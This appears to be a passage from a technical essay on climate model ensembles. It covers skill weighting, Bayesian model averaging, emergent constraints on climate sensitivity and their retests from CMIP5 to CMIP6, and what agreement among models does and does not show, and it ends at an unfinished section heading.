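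An example with two models shows the asymmetry. Suppose their errors are independent and average zero, with a typical size of 1.0 °C for the better model and 1.5 °C for the other. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these sizes. The table compares these weights with equal weights and with the weights chosen if the worse model is mistaken for the better one.

| Weighting | Weight on the better model | Mean squared error |
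|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.81 |
| Ideal | 69% | 0.69 |
| Ideal, but on the wrong model | 31% | 1.17 |
| Halfway to ideal | 60% | 0.72 |
| Halfway, but on the wrong model | 40% | 0.96 |

Compared with equal weighting, the ideal weights reduce the squared error by 0.12, and reversing them increases it by 0.36. For any two models with independent errors, the increase is three times the reduction, whatever the sizes of the errors. A researcher would therefore have to identify the better model more than three times out of four for full weighting to reduce the squared error on average.

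Climate scientists have reason to doubt that they can weight models' projections by how well the models simulate today's climate, since the CMIP3 models' errors in today's temperatures were almost unrelated to their projected warming. Katzenberger and colleagues add that the processes that matter may change as the planet warms. Weighting may also favour a cluster of similar mainstream models over an outlier that contains useful information.

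One could reply that the argument supports moderate weights as well as equal ones. Weights halfway between equal and ideal achieve three-quarters of the possible gain, and they lose much less than fully adjusted weights if the researcher favors the wrong model. On average, they improve on equal weights if the researcher is right more than five times in eight. The cautious choice of Dq = 0.8 for the US assessment follows similar reasoning.

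A second reply is that equal weighting itself favours centres that submit more versions of a model. If one centre submits four versions and another submits one, the first has four times the influence. The argument about choosing the wrong model does not apply to exact duplicates, because a researcher can discount them without judging which model is better.

For some questions, the link between how well a model simulates the present and how well it projects the future is fairly clear. In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues weighted models by skill and independence to project Arctic sea ice, and found a faster decline and a narrower range than with equal weights. A model that already has far too little ice can hardly give a useful date for the loss of the real ice. Knutti's team argued that treating all models equally makes no sense for questions like this. There is no comparably direct reason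 to weight projections of global warming by, say, how well models simulate average air pressure.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats each weight as the probability that a model is the right one, given the observations. Sanderson and colleagues point out that their scheme has a rough Bayesian interpretation, in which the independence weight acts as a model's prior probability and the skill weight measures how well the model explains the data.

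Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, used the method to estimate how much the world warms for each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. For each of 37 CMIP6 models, they fitted a straight line to the simulated temperatures:

y = α + βx + u

Here y is the global temperature in a given year and x is the total carbon dioxide emitted by then. The slope β is the warming per unit of emissions, and u is a fluctuation that partly carries over from one year to the next. They then compared each model's line with the observed temperatures for 2016–2024. If σ² is the average squared error that remains after allowing for the carry-over, the model's weight is proportional to

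(σ²)^(−n/2)

where n = 9, the number of years.

The American GISS-E2-1-G model got the largest weight, 11%, and seven models got almost none. The weighted average of β was 0.58 °C per trillion tonnes, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.79. The IPCC's sixth assessment gave 0.45 °C, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63. That range extends one standard deviation either side of the average, so it contains about two-thirds of the probability. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a 90% interval, which makes their own interval look wider than the IPCC's. A 90% interval calculated from the IPCC's figures would run from about 0.15 to 0.75, so the new interval is narrower.

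With the new estimate, the projected temperature for 2100 is about 0.3 °C higher than with the IPCC's, and the 90% interval narrows from 1.43 to 1.22 °C. The team tested the method by reconstructing temperatures for 1961–2014 and by predicting the years up to 2024 from shorter records. Most observations fell within the predicted intervals. These checks are useful, but forecasting a few years ahead is a weak test of a projection for 2100.

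The weights are based on only nine years of data. Because σ enters to the ninth power, a model whose typical error is 20% smaller gets more than seven times the weight. In so short a record, the timing of an El Niño could easily cause a 20% difference in error. The method corrects for dependence only by grouping runs of the same named model, so closely related models such as CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM count separately. The simulations also include methane, aerosols and other drivers, so β probably includes some warming that carbon dioxide did not cause. This may explain part of the difference from the IPCC's figure, which is for carbon dioxide alone.

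Other statistical methods have produced still narrower ranges. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Li and Cummins, who combined 31 models to estimate an ECS of 3.3 °C, with a 95% interval of 3.18 to 3.44 °C. An interval this narrow would be plausible only if the models scattered independently around the real climate, and the evidence contradicts that. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of weighting methods by Wootten and colleagues, in which Bayesian averaging reduced uncertainty more than skill-based weighting but was sensitive to its input assumptions.

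### What the years since 2014 can add

The CMIP6 historical simulations end in 2014, so later observations can test the models against data that developers could not have used for tuning. Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much these observations could reduce uncertainty about warming by 2050. They treated a simulation by the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM as reality and fitted a simple climate model with two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling. With data up to 2014, many combinations of values fitted equally well. Adding data from 2015–2025 ruled out many of them and roughly halved the variance of the projected warming.

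They still don't rank models by how much each has warmed since 2014, because that is a single number and internal variability will sometimes make a worse model look better. They use it only to flag models that are inconsistent with the observed warming. Jiang's team takes a greater risk by using a similar record to calculate precise weights.

Rankings based on more data still depend on which aspect of climate is measured. In the benchmark's example results, NorESM2-LM best matched year-to-year changes since 2014, while NorESM2-MM and CESM2 best matched the geographical pattern of the recent climate. Watson-Parris and colleagues consider equal weighting less than ideal, but they see no consensus on how observations of the present climate should constrain projections in general. Rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extremes are especially difficult to constrain.

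### What a perfect-model test cannot detect

Most of the evidence that weighting works comes from perfect-model tests, in which a climate model stands in for reality. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing a stand-in that is less similar to the models being weighted. Brunner and colleagues, for example, tested weighted CMIP6 models against CMIP5 simulations. But many CMIP6 models were developed from CMIP5 models and may share their errors.

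Chandler's equation for shared errors, mᵢ = T + Δ + eᵢ, shows why this matters. If model k takes the place of reality, the error of model i becomes

mᵢ − mₖ = eᵢ − eₖ

The shared error Δ cancels out, so the test gives the same result whether Δ is zero or 2 °C. A weighted range that passes may therefore still miss the real climate. The test also cannot show that a link between present errors and future warming holds outside the models. If all the models represent low clouds in a similar way, those with realistic clouds today may predict each other's future warming well but still be wrong about the real warming.

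Satellite data show one error that models share. Watson-Parris and colleagues compared CMIP6 models with the observed rise in the Earth's energy imbalance between 2015 and 2024, and every model they scored underestimated the rise by about half. A perfect-model test would not reveal the problem, because the model standing in for reality would underestimate the rise too. The shared input files may be part of the cause, because they leave out the 2020 cut in sulphur from ship fuel and the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga eruption added to the stratosphere in 2022. Reweighting the models cannot correct the shortfall, because an average with positive weights always lies within their range.

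## Emergent constraints

To apply an emergent constraint, researchers look for something measurable today that varies from model to model in step with a future change. They then use the real measurement and that relation to estimate the future change. A model that gets today's value badly wrong is still useful because it helps to show how the two quantities are related, whereas skill weighting would give that model less weight.

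### From a scatter plot to a projection

Call the measurable quantity x and the future change y. The researcher calculates x from each model's simulation of the recent past and y from the same model's simulation of the future, plots one point per model, and fits a straight line:

ŷ = a + bx

Putting the observed value, x₀, into this equation gives the best estimate of y. Each model supplies only one point, so the line emerges only from the whole ensemble. Sansom and colleagues call such a line an "emergent relationship" and reserve "emergent constraint" for cases where there are physical reasons to think it also holds in the real climate.

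The range around the estimate depends first on how far the models scatter around the line. For M models, the variance of this scatter is

s² = Σ(yₘ − ŷₘ)² / (M − 2)

and the variance of the prediction is approximately

σ² = s² + s² [1/M + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²] + b²σₒ²

The middle term is the uncertainty in the fitted line. It is smallest when the observed value equals the models' average, x̄, and grows with the difference between them. The last term is the measurement error, since an error of σₒ in x becomes an error of bσₒ in y. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the terms for the scatter and the line. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, gives the term for the observation.

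With a perfect observation and a very large ensemble, only s² remains. If r is the correlation between x and y, the standard deviation of y then shrinks from its spread across the models, σ_y, to

σ_y √(1 − r²)

The table shows how much the range narrows in this ideal case and when the observational error is half the models' spread in x.

| Correlation | Perfect observation | Error half the models' spread |
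|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 43% |

A correlation of 0.7 narrows the range by at most 29%, though it would look persuasive on a scatter plot. With 16 models and an observation one standard deviation from their average, uncertainty in the fitted line reduces the 20% narrowing in the last column to about 14%. If the observational error is as large as the models' spread in x, the range does not shrink at all, however high the correlation. In 2015, for example, Chen Zhou and colleagues found that the cloud feedback under warming was closely related across models to the response of clouds to year-to-year fluctuations, but the real response was too uncertain for the relation to be much use.

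Internal variability also flattens the fitted line, because chance fluctuations add random error to the models' x values. If the variance of these fluctuations is a quarter of the true variance between models, the slope is about 20% too small. Averaging several runs of each model reduces the problem. Sansom's team instead accounted for the fluctuations in its statistical method and applied it to the Arctic, where a model's warming depends partly on how much sea ice it has today. The constraint lowered projected temperatures by more than 2 °C in some places and reduced the uncertainty by up to 30%.

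### Snow in spring

In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu published what became the standard example of an emergent constraint. Snow reflects far more sunlight than bare ground, so when warming melts it, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further. The strength of this snow albedo feedback varies almost threefold among models, and this spread accounts for a significant part of the uncertainty in projected warming over northern land outside the tropics.

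Snow-albedo feedback also operates every spring, as snow retreats and the ground warms. Hall and Qu compared its strength in the seasonal cycle with its strength under climate change. The two were closely related across the models, so a model that underestimates the spring feedback, which satellites can measure, is likely to underestimate the feedback under global warming.

A simple calculation shows why a seasonal cycle can predict a change that takes a century. Suppose some quantity, such as snow cover, adjusts to temperature over a typical time τ. If temperature rises and falls once a year, then

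long-term sensitivity = (seasonal swing in the quantity / seasonal swing in temperature) × √(1 + ω²τ²)

where ω is 2π per year. If snow cover adjusts within two weeks, the square root is 1.03, so the seasonal ratio is almost exactly the long-term sensitivity. For a forest that takes 20 years to adjust its store of carbon, the square root is about 126. A researcher would then need an accurate value of τ for every model and for the real forest, and the seasonal cycle alone would reveal little.

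The relation Hall and Qu found has held in CMIP's third, fifth and sixth phases. But Williamson and colleagues noted in a 2020 review that the spread in the spring feedback across models had not shrunk meaningfully since 2006, even though developers could compare their models with satellite data.

Even this kind of relation has limits. In 2019 Chad Thackeray and Hall found a similar constraint for sea ice, whose summer retreat also exposes a darker surface. The constraint breaks down in the second half of the century, when most models have no summer ice left. Testing the relation only on the next few decades would not reveal this.

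### Temperature fluctuations and climate sensitivity

In 2018, Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson proposed estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) from the ordinary fluctuations of global temperature. Both depend on how much extra heat the planet loses to space as it warms. If it loses little, chance warm spells are larger and last longer, and carbon dioxide causes more warming.

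The theory treats the climate as a single box:

C dT/dt = Q + λT

T is the departure of global temperature from its average, C is the heat capacity of the box, Q is the random heating and cooling that weather causes, and λ is the feedback parameter, which is negative. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, give the solution. If Q has a typical size of σ_Q and τ = C/|λ|, measured in years, then the standard deviation of temperature and the correlation between one year and the next are

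σ_T = σ_Q / (|λ| √(2τ))

α = e^(−1/τ)

Each depends on the heat capacity as well as on λ, so neither is enough by itself. But C drops out when they are combined into a single measure of variability, Ψ:

Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 |λ|)

ECS is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, F₂, divided by |λ|. Therefore

ECS = √2 (F₂/σ_Q) Ψ

If F₂ and σ_Q are roughly the same in every model, ECS is proportional to Ψ, and a researcher can calculate Ψ from the temperature record alone.

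Cox and his colleagues tested this on 16 CMIP5 models, one from each centre, using temperatures from 1880 to 2016. They removed the warming trend by subtracting a straight line from each 55-year window. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77, and the constrained ECS was 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. The IPCC's likely range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refitted the line and obtained an intercept of 1.23 °C, a slope of 12.06 and a scatter of 0.59 °C. The observed Ψ is 0.13, with an error of 0.016, so the best estimate is 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13, or 2.8 °C. The observational error contributes 12.06 × 0.016, or 0.19 °C, which brings the total standard deviation to 0.62 °C. Two-thirds of the probability lies between about 2.2 and 3.4 °C.

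The theory implies an intercept of zero, but the fitted value is more than two and a half standard deviations above that, which is a small warning sign.

### The dispute over the theory

Several groups published objections in 2018. Martin Rypdal and colleagues questioned the single-box model because the real ocean has a deep layer that takes centuries to warm. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse responded by solving two more realistic models, one with a separate box for the deep ocean and one in which heat diffuses downwards. ECS is not strictly proportional to Ψ in either model, but the proportionality is a good approximation for the parameter values that fit CMIP5 models. This is because Ψ depends mostly on how the surface adjusts, which takes about 4 years, compared with about 250 for the deep ocean. James Annan and colleagues still disagreed in 2020, and reported that the linear relation failed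 when they added a deep ocean.

Others objected to how Cox's team removed the trend. Subtracting straight lines leaves some of the response to volcanic eruptions and other outside drivers in the data, so Ψ measures more than random fluctuation. Better methods of removing this response slightly weakened the relation. Cox and his colleagues accepted the criticism but argued that the leftover response helps, because more sensitive models simulate a stronger response to the same eruption, which spreads the models along the line in order of sensitivity. The defence is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the constraint then relies partly on the response to volcanoes and not only on the theory of random fluctuations.

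The relation nearly disappeared when tested on the newer CMIP6 models. Schlund and colleagues found that Ψ explained 31% of the variance in ECS across CMIP5 models but only 1% across CMIP6 models. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), including all three researchers who originally proposed the constraint, investigated why in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*.

They traced the failure to σ_Q, the size of the random heating and cooling. In CMIP5, σ_Q was unrelated to ECS, as the theory requires, with a correlation of −0.09. In CMIP6 the correlation was −0.58, so the more sensitive models tended to have weaker random heating and cooling, which offsets the effect of their higher sensitivity on Ψ. For example, a model with half the |λ| and half the σ_Q of another has the same Ψ but twice the ECS. Nobody yet knows why this correlation appeared in the newer models.

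Dividing Ψ by σ_Q restored a strong relation in both ensembles, and the team concluded that the underlying theory is sound. But some of the restored correlation is built in, because they calculated σ_Q partly from λ, which they had estimated from the same warming experiment that gives ECS. In a more convincing check, the team replaced each CMIP6 model with a one-box version that had the same λ but a fixed σ_Q. These simple versions showed a much stronger correlation between Ψ and ECS than the full models did. The new relation still cannot serve as a constraint, because nobody can measure the real σ_Q well enough.

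The 2024 paper also shows how much the correlation between Ψ and ECS can depend on which runs are chosen. Many centres ran the historical experiment several times, and Cox's team had used one run from each model. When Williamson and colleagues picked the CMIP5 runs at random 1,000 times, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.82, though most selections fell well between these extremes.

### The assumption that reality follows the line

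Reading y off the line assumes that the real climate obeys the same relation as the models, with the same scatter. Statistically, this treats reality as exchangeable with any model that has the same x. Williamson and Sansom consider this assumption indefensible if even one relevant process is missing from all the models. A perfect fit across the ensemble would not justify it, because the fit shows only how the models relate to one another.

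They give reality its own line:

y* = β₀* + β₁*x* + e*

The asterisks mark real-world values. The intercept β₀* and slope β₁* are centred on the models' values but may differ from them, and the scatter e* may also be larger than the models'. Setting these extra uncertainties to zero gives the usual method.

Because there is only one real climate, the meaning of a slope for reality is not obvious. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining that modellers keep improving their models and submitting large new ensembles. Each generation would have a slightly different slope, and β₁* is the value at which the slope would eventually settle.

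No data exist to estimate how far this final slope might be from today's, so under the framework a researcher has to judge how likely the relation is to be real. "Likely", for example, means 66% confidence, and the method then allows a 17% chance that the true slope is zero or has the opposite sign. The table shows the resulting 66% ranges for ECS from two constraints. One is based on temperature fluctuations. The other, which Steven Sherwood and colleagues published in 2014, is based on how air mixes in the lower atmosphere over tropical oceans.

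| Confidence in the relation | Temperature fluctuations (°C) | Mixing of air (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 2.2–3.4 | 3.6–5.0 |
| Virtually certain (99%) | 2.2–3.4 | 3.4–5.2 |
| Very likely (90%) | 2.1–3.5 | 3.2–5.5 |
| Likely (66%) | 1.8–3.8 | 2.6–6.0 |

The two ranges in the top row do not overlap, although both come from CMIP5 models. Williamson and Sansom warn against simply averaging such results or favouring values on which several constraints agree. Each constraint rests on an assumption about what the leftover scatter contains, and these assumptions contradict one another.

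Moderate doubt about the emergent relationship has little effect on the climate sensitivity range inferred from temperature fluctuations. One reason is that the observed Ψ of 0.13 is close to the models' average of about 0.15, where changing the slope of the fitted line barely changes the estimate. Doubt matters more when the observation lies towards one end of the models' range.

The framework also has an acknowledged limitation, which is that lower confidence widens the range but does not change the best estimate. If every model omits a process that would add half a degree of warming, the real climate lies above the line, and the wider range is still centred too low.

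Even 50% confidence in the relation gives a range of about 1.6 to 4.1 °C, narrower than the IPCC's range at the time. A researcher could seem to learn something from a relation that is as likely to be wrong as right. Williamson and Sansom therefore would not use the framework, even with low confidence, for a relation found only by searching for high correlations.

### Predictors found by chance

A climate model produces thousands of quantities, and any of them could serve as the predictor x. If a researcher tests 10,000 predictors that have nothing to do with ECS, about 500 will pass the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, and about 10 will pass at p = 0.001. To reach p = 0.001, a predictor needs a correlation of 0.74 with 16 models but only 0.57 with 30.

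The constraint from temperature fluctuations had a correlation of 0.77 across 16 models. If the two quantities were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would have a probability of about 1 in 2,000. This is good evidence if the researchers chose the predictor in advance from theory, but weak evidence if they found it by searching through many candidates, because about five of every 10,000 unrelated predictors would do as well by chance.

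Shared code makes the problem worse because the calculation of p assumes that the models are independent. If 30 models carry only as much information as 15, a correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of about 0.027, and roughly 270 of the 10,000 useless predictors would reach that correlation, rather than 10. Using one model per centre, as Cox's team did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Williamson and Sansom used random numbers to show that searching through many model outputs can turn up strong correlations by chance. They created 43 imaginary models, each with 10,000 unrelated outputs, and looked for the highest correlation between any two outputs. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.85.

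In 2014 Peter Caldwell and colleagues showed with statistical tests that chance could produce many apparent predictors of ECS in the CMIP archive. Four years later they examined 19 published constraints on ECS. They broke each model's sensitivity into separate feedbacks and checked whether each predictor was related to the feedback proposed to explain it. Only four constraints were credible by this standard, while the others either failed the check or could not be tested this way. The team also applied five constraints derived from earlier ensembles to CMIP5, where only one still worked.

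The 2018 study also found that many of the predictors were related to one another. Several described clouds or circulation in the Southern Hemisphere and may all reflect a single mechanism. In CMIP5, differences in how clouds responded to warming accounted for most of the differences in ECS between models, so almost anything related to clouds was likely to correlate with ECS. Agreement among such constraints is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

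Searching the data is still a legitimate way to find candidate constraints. The 2020 review by Williamson and colleagues compares it to the discovery of links between weather in distant places, which researchers often notice in the data before they can explain them. But a search can only suggest a relation. Researchers then have to find the mechanism and test the relation on models that were not used in the search.

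### Constraints retested on newer models

Schlund and colleagues ran such a test on 11 published constraints on ECS, none of them derived from CMIP6. The table shows seven of them. R² is the share of the variance in ECS that the predictor explains, and the ECS figures are 66% ranges.

| Predictor | R², CMIP5 | R², CMIP6 | ECS from CMIP5 (°C) | ECS from CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tropical low-cloud reflection with sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
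| Temperature fluctuations | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Mixing of air over tropical oceans | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | 0.18 | below 0.01 | 2.97 ± 0.75 | 3.75 ± 1.11 |
| Rainfall error in the south-east Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
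| Seasonal change in low cloud with sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

Eight of the 11 relations were significant at p = 0.05 in CMIP5, and five in CMIP6. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant relations out of 11, so the constraints contain some real information. But from CMIP5 to CMIP6 the 66% ranges widened by 51% on average and the best estimates rose by 12%, so a researcher who had trusted the CMIP5 ranges would have been overconfident.

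Clouds are part of the explanation. In CMIP5, differences in ECS between models came mostly from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and many constraints used predictors related to those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also became important, apparently because several centres had changed how their models treat droplets that stay liquid below freezing. A predictor based on subtropical clouds captures little of this new source of disagreement. Average ECS also rose without a matching change in the predictors, which lifted the fitted lines and raised the best estimates.

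This suggests that the older, simpler models agreed on the relation partly because they left out the same complications. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint based on one process is best understood as constraining that process rather than ECS, which results from many processes.

The last row of the table shows how much a retest can depend on the choice of models. Chengxing Zhai and colleagues used 15 CMIP5 models in 2015, and with nearly the same set Schlund's team found an R² of 0.38. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models lowered it to 0.05, yet in CMIP6 it was 0.62. A constraint may therefore pass or fail a single retest by luck.

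Rainfall constraints have had mixed results too. In 2015 Anthony DeAngelis and colleagues linked the increase in global rainfall per degree of warming to how strongly water vapour absorbs sunlight. This relation was weaker in CMIP6 but still present. A 2018 constraint on the same quantity, based on the effect of clouds on heat radiation, disappeared in CMIP6.

### Relations that come from shared simplifications

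A relation can be physically reasonable, statistically significant and stable from one model generation to the next, and still be a product of how people build models. Suppose every model uses the same formula for low clouds, with one uncertain parameter that controls how the clouds respond to both a warm year and a century of warming. The two responses will be almost perfectly correlated across the ensemble. If real clouds also respond over a century to something that hardly changes from year to year, the real climate will lie off the line fitted to the models, and the scatter plot will not show the discrepancy.

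Such relations are easy to find in perturbed-parameter ensembles, whose members share all their equations. In 2011 Matthew Collins and colleagues found that one part of the cloud feedback was closely correlated with climate sensitivity across variants of the British model HadCM3. The correlation was absent among separately built models. However, a multi-model ensemble may behave in the same way if its members share a formula. In a 2021 paper, Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues examined structural errors of this kind in emergent constraints. Constraints that start from a simple theory carry the same risk, because the theory may resemble the models' simplified formulas more closely than it resembles the real climate.

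Errors that cancel within each model can similarly bias a constraint. Many models simulate too little evaporation of rain from leaves and offset it with too much evaporation through plants. Suppose the real amounts are 20 and 50 units and the models give about 10 and 60. The total is right, but a constraint that uses evaporation through plants as x would place the real climate at 50. On the line fitted across the models, that value corresponds to a drier planet than the real one. The projection would therefore be wrong even if the observation and the line were both accurate.

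Published constraints could also influence the next generation of models, because developers may adjust their models, consciously or not, towards the values the constraints favour. For example, adding the limits that scarce nitrogen places on plant growth would reduce the carbon that a model's forests absorb. A team that wanted to stay within an earlier constraint might then exaggerate how much carbon dioxide stimulates growth. Such adjustments would leave too little spread between models to retest the original relation properly. Williamson and colleagues raised this risk in their 2020 review but had not seen it happen.

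### What the lasting constraints have in common

In the snow constraint, x and y are the same process on two timescales, with few intermediate steps where something else could interfere. Constraints on individual cloud types are the closest to this. One of them links the thickness of low cloud in a warmer climate to its response to temperature today, and has a simple explanation based on how much water warm air holds. This link appeared in both CMIP3 and CMIP5. The 2020 review describes the response of subtropical low clouds to sea temperature as the most robust basis for constraints on ECS itself, though satellites have recorded these clouds for only a short time.

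The carbon cycle provides a similar case. In warm years, tropical land releases carbon and atmospheric carbon dioxide rises faster. Models in which this year-to-year effect is stronger also lose more tropical carbon under long-term warming. The models' losses ranged from 29 to 133 billion tonnes per degree of warming, and in 2013 Cox and colleagues used the relation to constrain the loss to 53 ± 17 billion tonnes per degree. The relation appeared in two separate ensembles, although few of their models included nitrogen.

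A constraint derived from theory can still fail in newer models. The constraint from temperature fluctuations had an explicit derivation, but one assumption that held in CMIP5 failed in CMIP6. The theory made it possible to identify that assumption. Survival in newer models does not guarantee that a constraint has a physical mechanism. Evgeny Volodin's 2008 constraint, based on cloud cover in the tropics and southern mid-latitudes, has remained significant in three generations of models, but nobody has a convincing explanation for it. The constraint based on mixing of air has also survived, but experiments with perturbed parameters suggest that it works only with certain formulas for convection. New models inherit code from old ones, so a relation that comes from a shared formula can pass every retest.

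Constraints based on recent warming avoid one weakness of the cloud-based constraints. Warming since the 1970s and the transient climate response (TCR) both reflect the sum of all feedbacks, so a new source of disagreement among models about clouds should affect both. Separate studies estimated TCR at 1.67 °C from CMIP5 models and at 1.60 to 1.68 °C from CMIP6 models, although the unconstrained CMIP6 median was 1.95 °C. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates depend on how much aerosols have cooled the planet and how much of the observed trend was internal variability. An error in either would shift the estimates from both ensembles in the same direction.

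## What agreement among models shows, and the errors they share

When most climate models project that a region will get drier, their agreement looks like evidence that it will. The IPCC used this idea in its 2007 maps of rainfall change, shading only the areas where at least 66% of the models agreed on whether rainfall would rise or fall, and adding dots where at least 90% agreed (Power et al., 2012).

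If 24 independent models each had an even chance of projecting an increase or a decrease, at least 90% of them would agree on the direction of change in about one place in 28,000. If the 24 models carried only as much information as eight independent models, all eight would agree in one place in 128. The dots are therefore good evidence that the models are not producing noise, but weaker evidence that they are right, because an error common to all the models would also produce dots.

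### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement supports a claim only so far as it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | true) / P(agreement | false)

Suppose a model shows some effect with probability 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.3 if it is not. One such result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Five independent results multiply the odds by about 135, which raises a 50% probability to 99%. If the five models are identical, their results together multiply the odds by only 2.7, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%.

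Most real ensembles are somewhere in between, and even a small chance of a shared error removes most of the benefit. Suppose that, when the effect is not real, there is a 10% chance that a common mistake makes all five models show it. Otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each model's overall chance of a false result at 0.3. All five then show the effect with probability 0.33 if it is real and 0.10 if it is not, so their agreement raises the odds that it is real by a factor of 3.3. Unanimity among more models is even weaker evidence. With ten, the two probabilities are 0.11 and 0.10, so unanimity barely changes the odds, because about two of ten independent models should fail to show the effect even when it is real.

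In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) considered three things that agreement among climate models might show: that a claim is probably true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is less vulnerable to a mistaken assumption. If at least one model in an ensemble is very likely to be right, then a claim on which all the models agree is very likely to be true. But that condition requires either an ensemble that covers the plausible ways of representing the climate or a good record on similar questions. Parker concluded that none of the three arguments works for interesting claims about future climate, though she thought such arguments had better prospects in some other fields.

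Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found that climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence and seldom ask how independent the models are.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic. In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010), she objected that philosophers had dwelt on the models' weaknesses, and she described how observations support the models. She later argued that agreement counts as evidence when models share a causal core, such as the trapping of heat by greenhouse gases, and differ in other assumptions that have their own supporting evidence. If all these models reproduce twentieth-century warming, she argued, the shared core is the best explanation of their success.

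Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd's main example is the cause of warming that has already happened, while Parker's doubts concern changes that nobody can yet check. Lloyd's condition also helps to distinguish harmless shared assumptions from dangerous ones. Laboratory measurements show, independently of the models, that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but a borrowed formula for cumulus clouds may have no comparable support.

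Dethier accepts that agreement among models confirms little, but attributes this to the use of agreement as a measure rather than to the models themselves. Two models that project 2.1 and 2.2 °C of warming agree that it will exceed 2 °C, and so do two models that project 3 and 5 °C. Counting how many models agree discards the size of each projection, so other ways of using the same models should reveal more.

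A better-designed ensemble might make agreement among its models more informative. Jebeile and Crucifix take three requirements for such an ensemble from critics of CMIP: the models should be chosen by a rule, the ensemble should cover extreme possibilities as well as best guesses, and the models should be independent. But even an ensemble built by combining existing model components under a strict rule would lack any process that all the components leave out.

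### What the models got right together

Enough of the projected climate change has now happened to compare what models agree on with observations. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on 27 historical trends.

| Verdict | Trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most models get direction and size right | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour, marine heatwaves |
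| Direction right, size wrong or doubtful | 7 | Arctic sea ice, rainfall contrast between wet and dry tropics |
| Models and observations disagree | 6 | Tropical Pacific pattern, winter jet over the North Atlantic |
| Uncertain | 4 | Southern Hemisphere storm track |

Coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted the rise in global temperature before most of it occurred. They also predicted much of its geographic pattern, with land warming more than the sea and the Arctic warming most, and that the upper atmosphere would cool while the lower atmosphere warmed. Developers could not have tuned those models to the later warming, so their success is better evidence than a good fit from a recent model.

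Models also reproduce the increase in heavy rainfall for the world as a whole, and the growing difference between summer and winter sea temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere.

Some of the successes involve winds, which are harder to simulate than temperature. As the ozone hole grew, the band of westerly winds around Antarctica moved towards the pole. The models reproduce this shift and its pause once ozone began to recover. They also reproduce a weakening of the summer jet stream over Eurasia, which researchers attribute to aerosol pollution.

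In several disputes, the models were more accurate than the first observations suggested. An earlier study had reported that the coldest night of the year was getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, while nearly all simulations showed it getting warmer. Simpson and colleagues describe how other researchers traced the difference to the loss of weather stations over time in the warmer, southern part of the region, which created a false cooling trend. After correction, the station data show slight warming, well within the range of 300 simulations.

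The apparent pause in global warming between 1998 and 2012 has a similar history. The temperature record with the clearest pause had poor coverage of the fast-warming Arctic. Many people had also compared the one real climate with an average of many model runs, in which most natural fluctuations cancel. When researchers made a model follow observed tropical Pacific temperatures, it reproduced the slowdown. Warming then resumed, and 2024 was 1.47 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average.

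Disagreements between models and observations about the width of the tropics also shrank once researchers had better data and properly accounted for internal variability. Such a mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the models are wrong, particularly when the observational record is short.

Many of these successes meet Lloyd's condition. Basic physics gives reasons to expect more water vapour in warmer air, a cooler stratosphere and faster warming in the Arctic, so the case for these changes has never depended on how many models agree. Agreement on them deserves far more confidence than equal agreement on where a storm track will move.

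A model can reproduce a trend correctly for the wrong reason. CMIP5 models matched the decline in Arctic sea ice only in runs where the planet warmed more than it really had. The scores in the table also don't measure how often climate models are right in general, because mismatches are easier to publish than matches, and researchers who check enough regions, variables and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

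### The Pacific pattern

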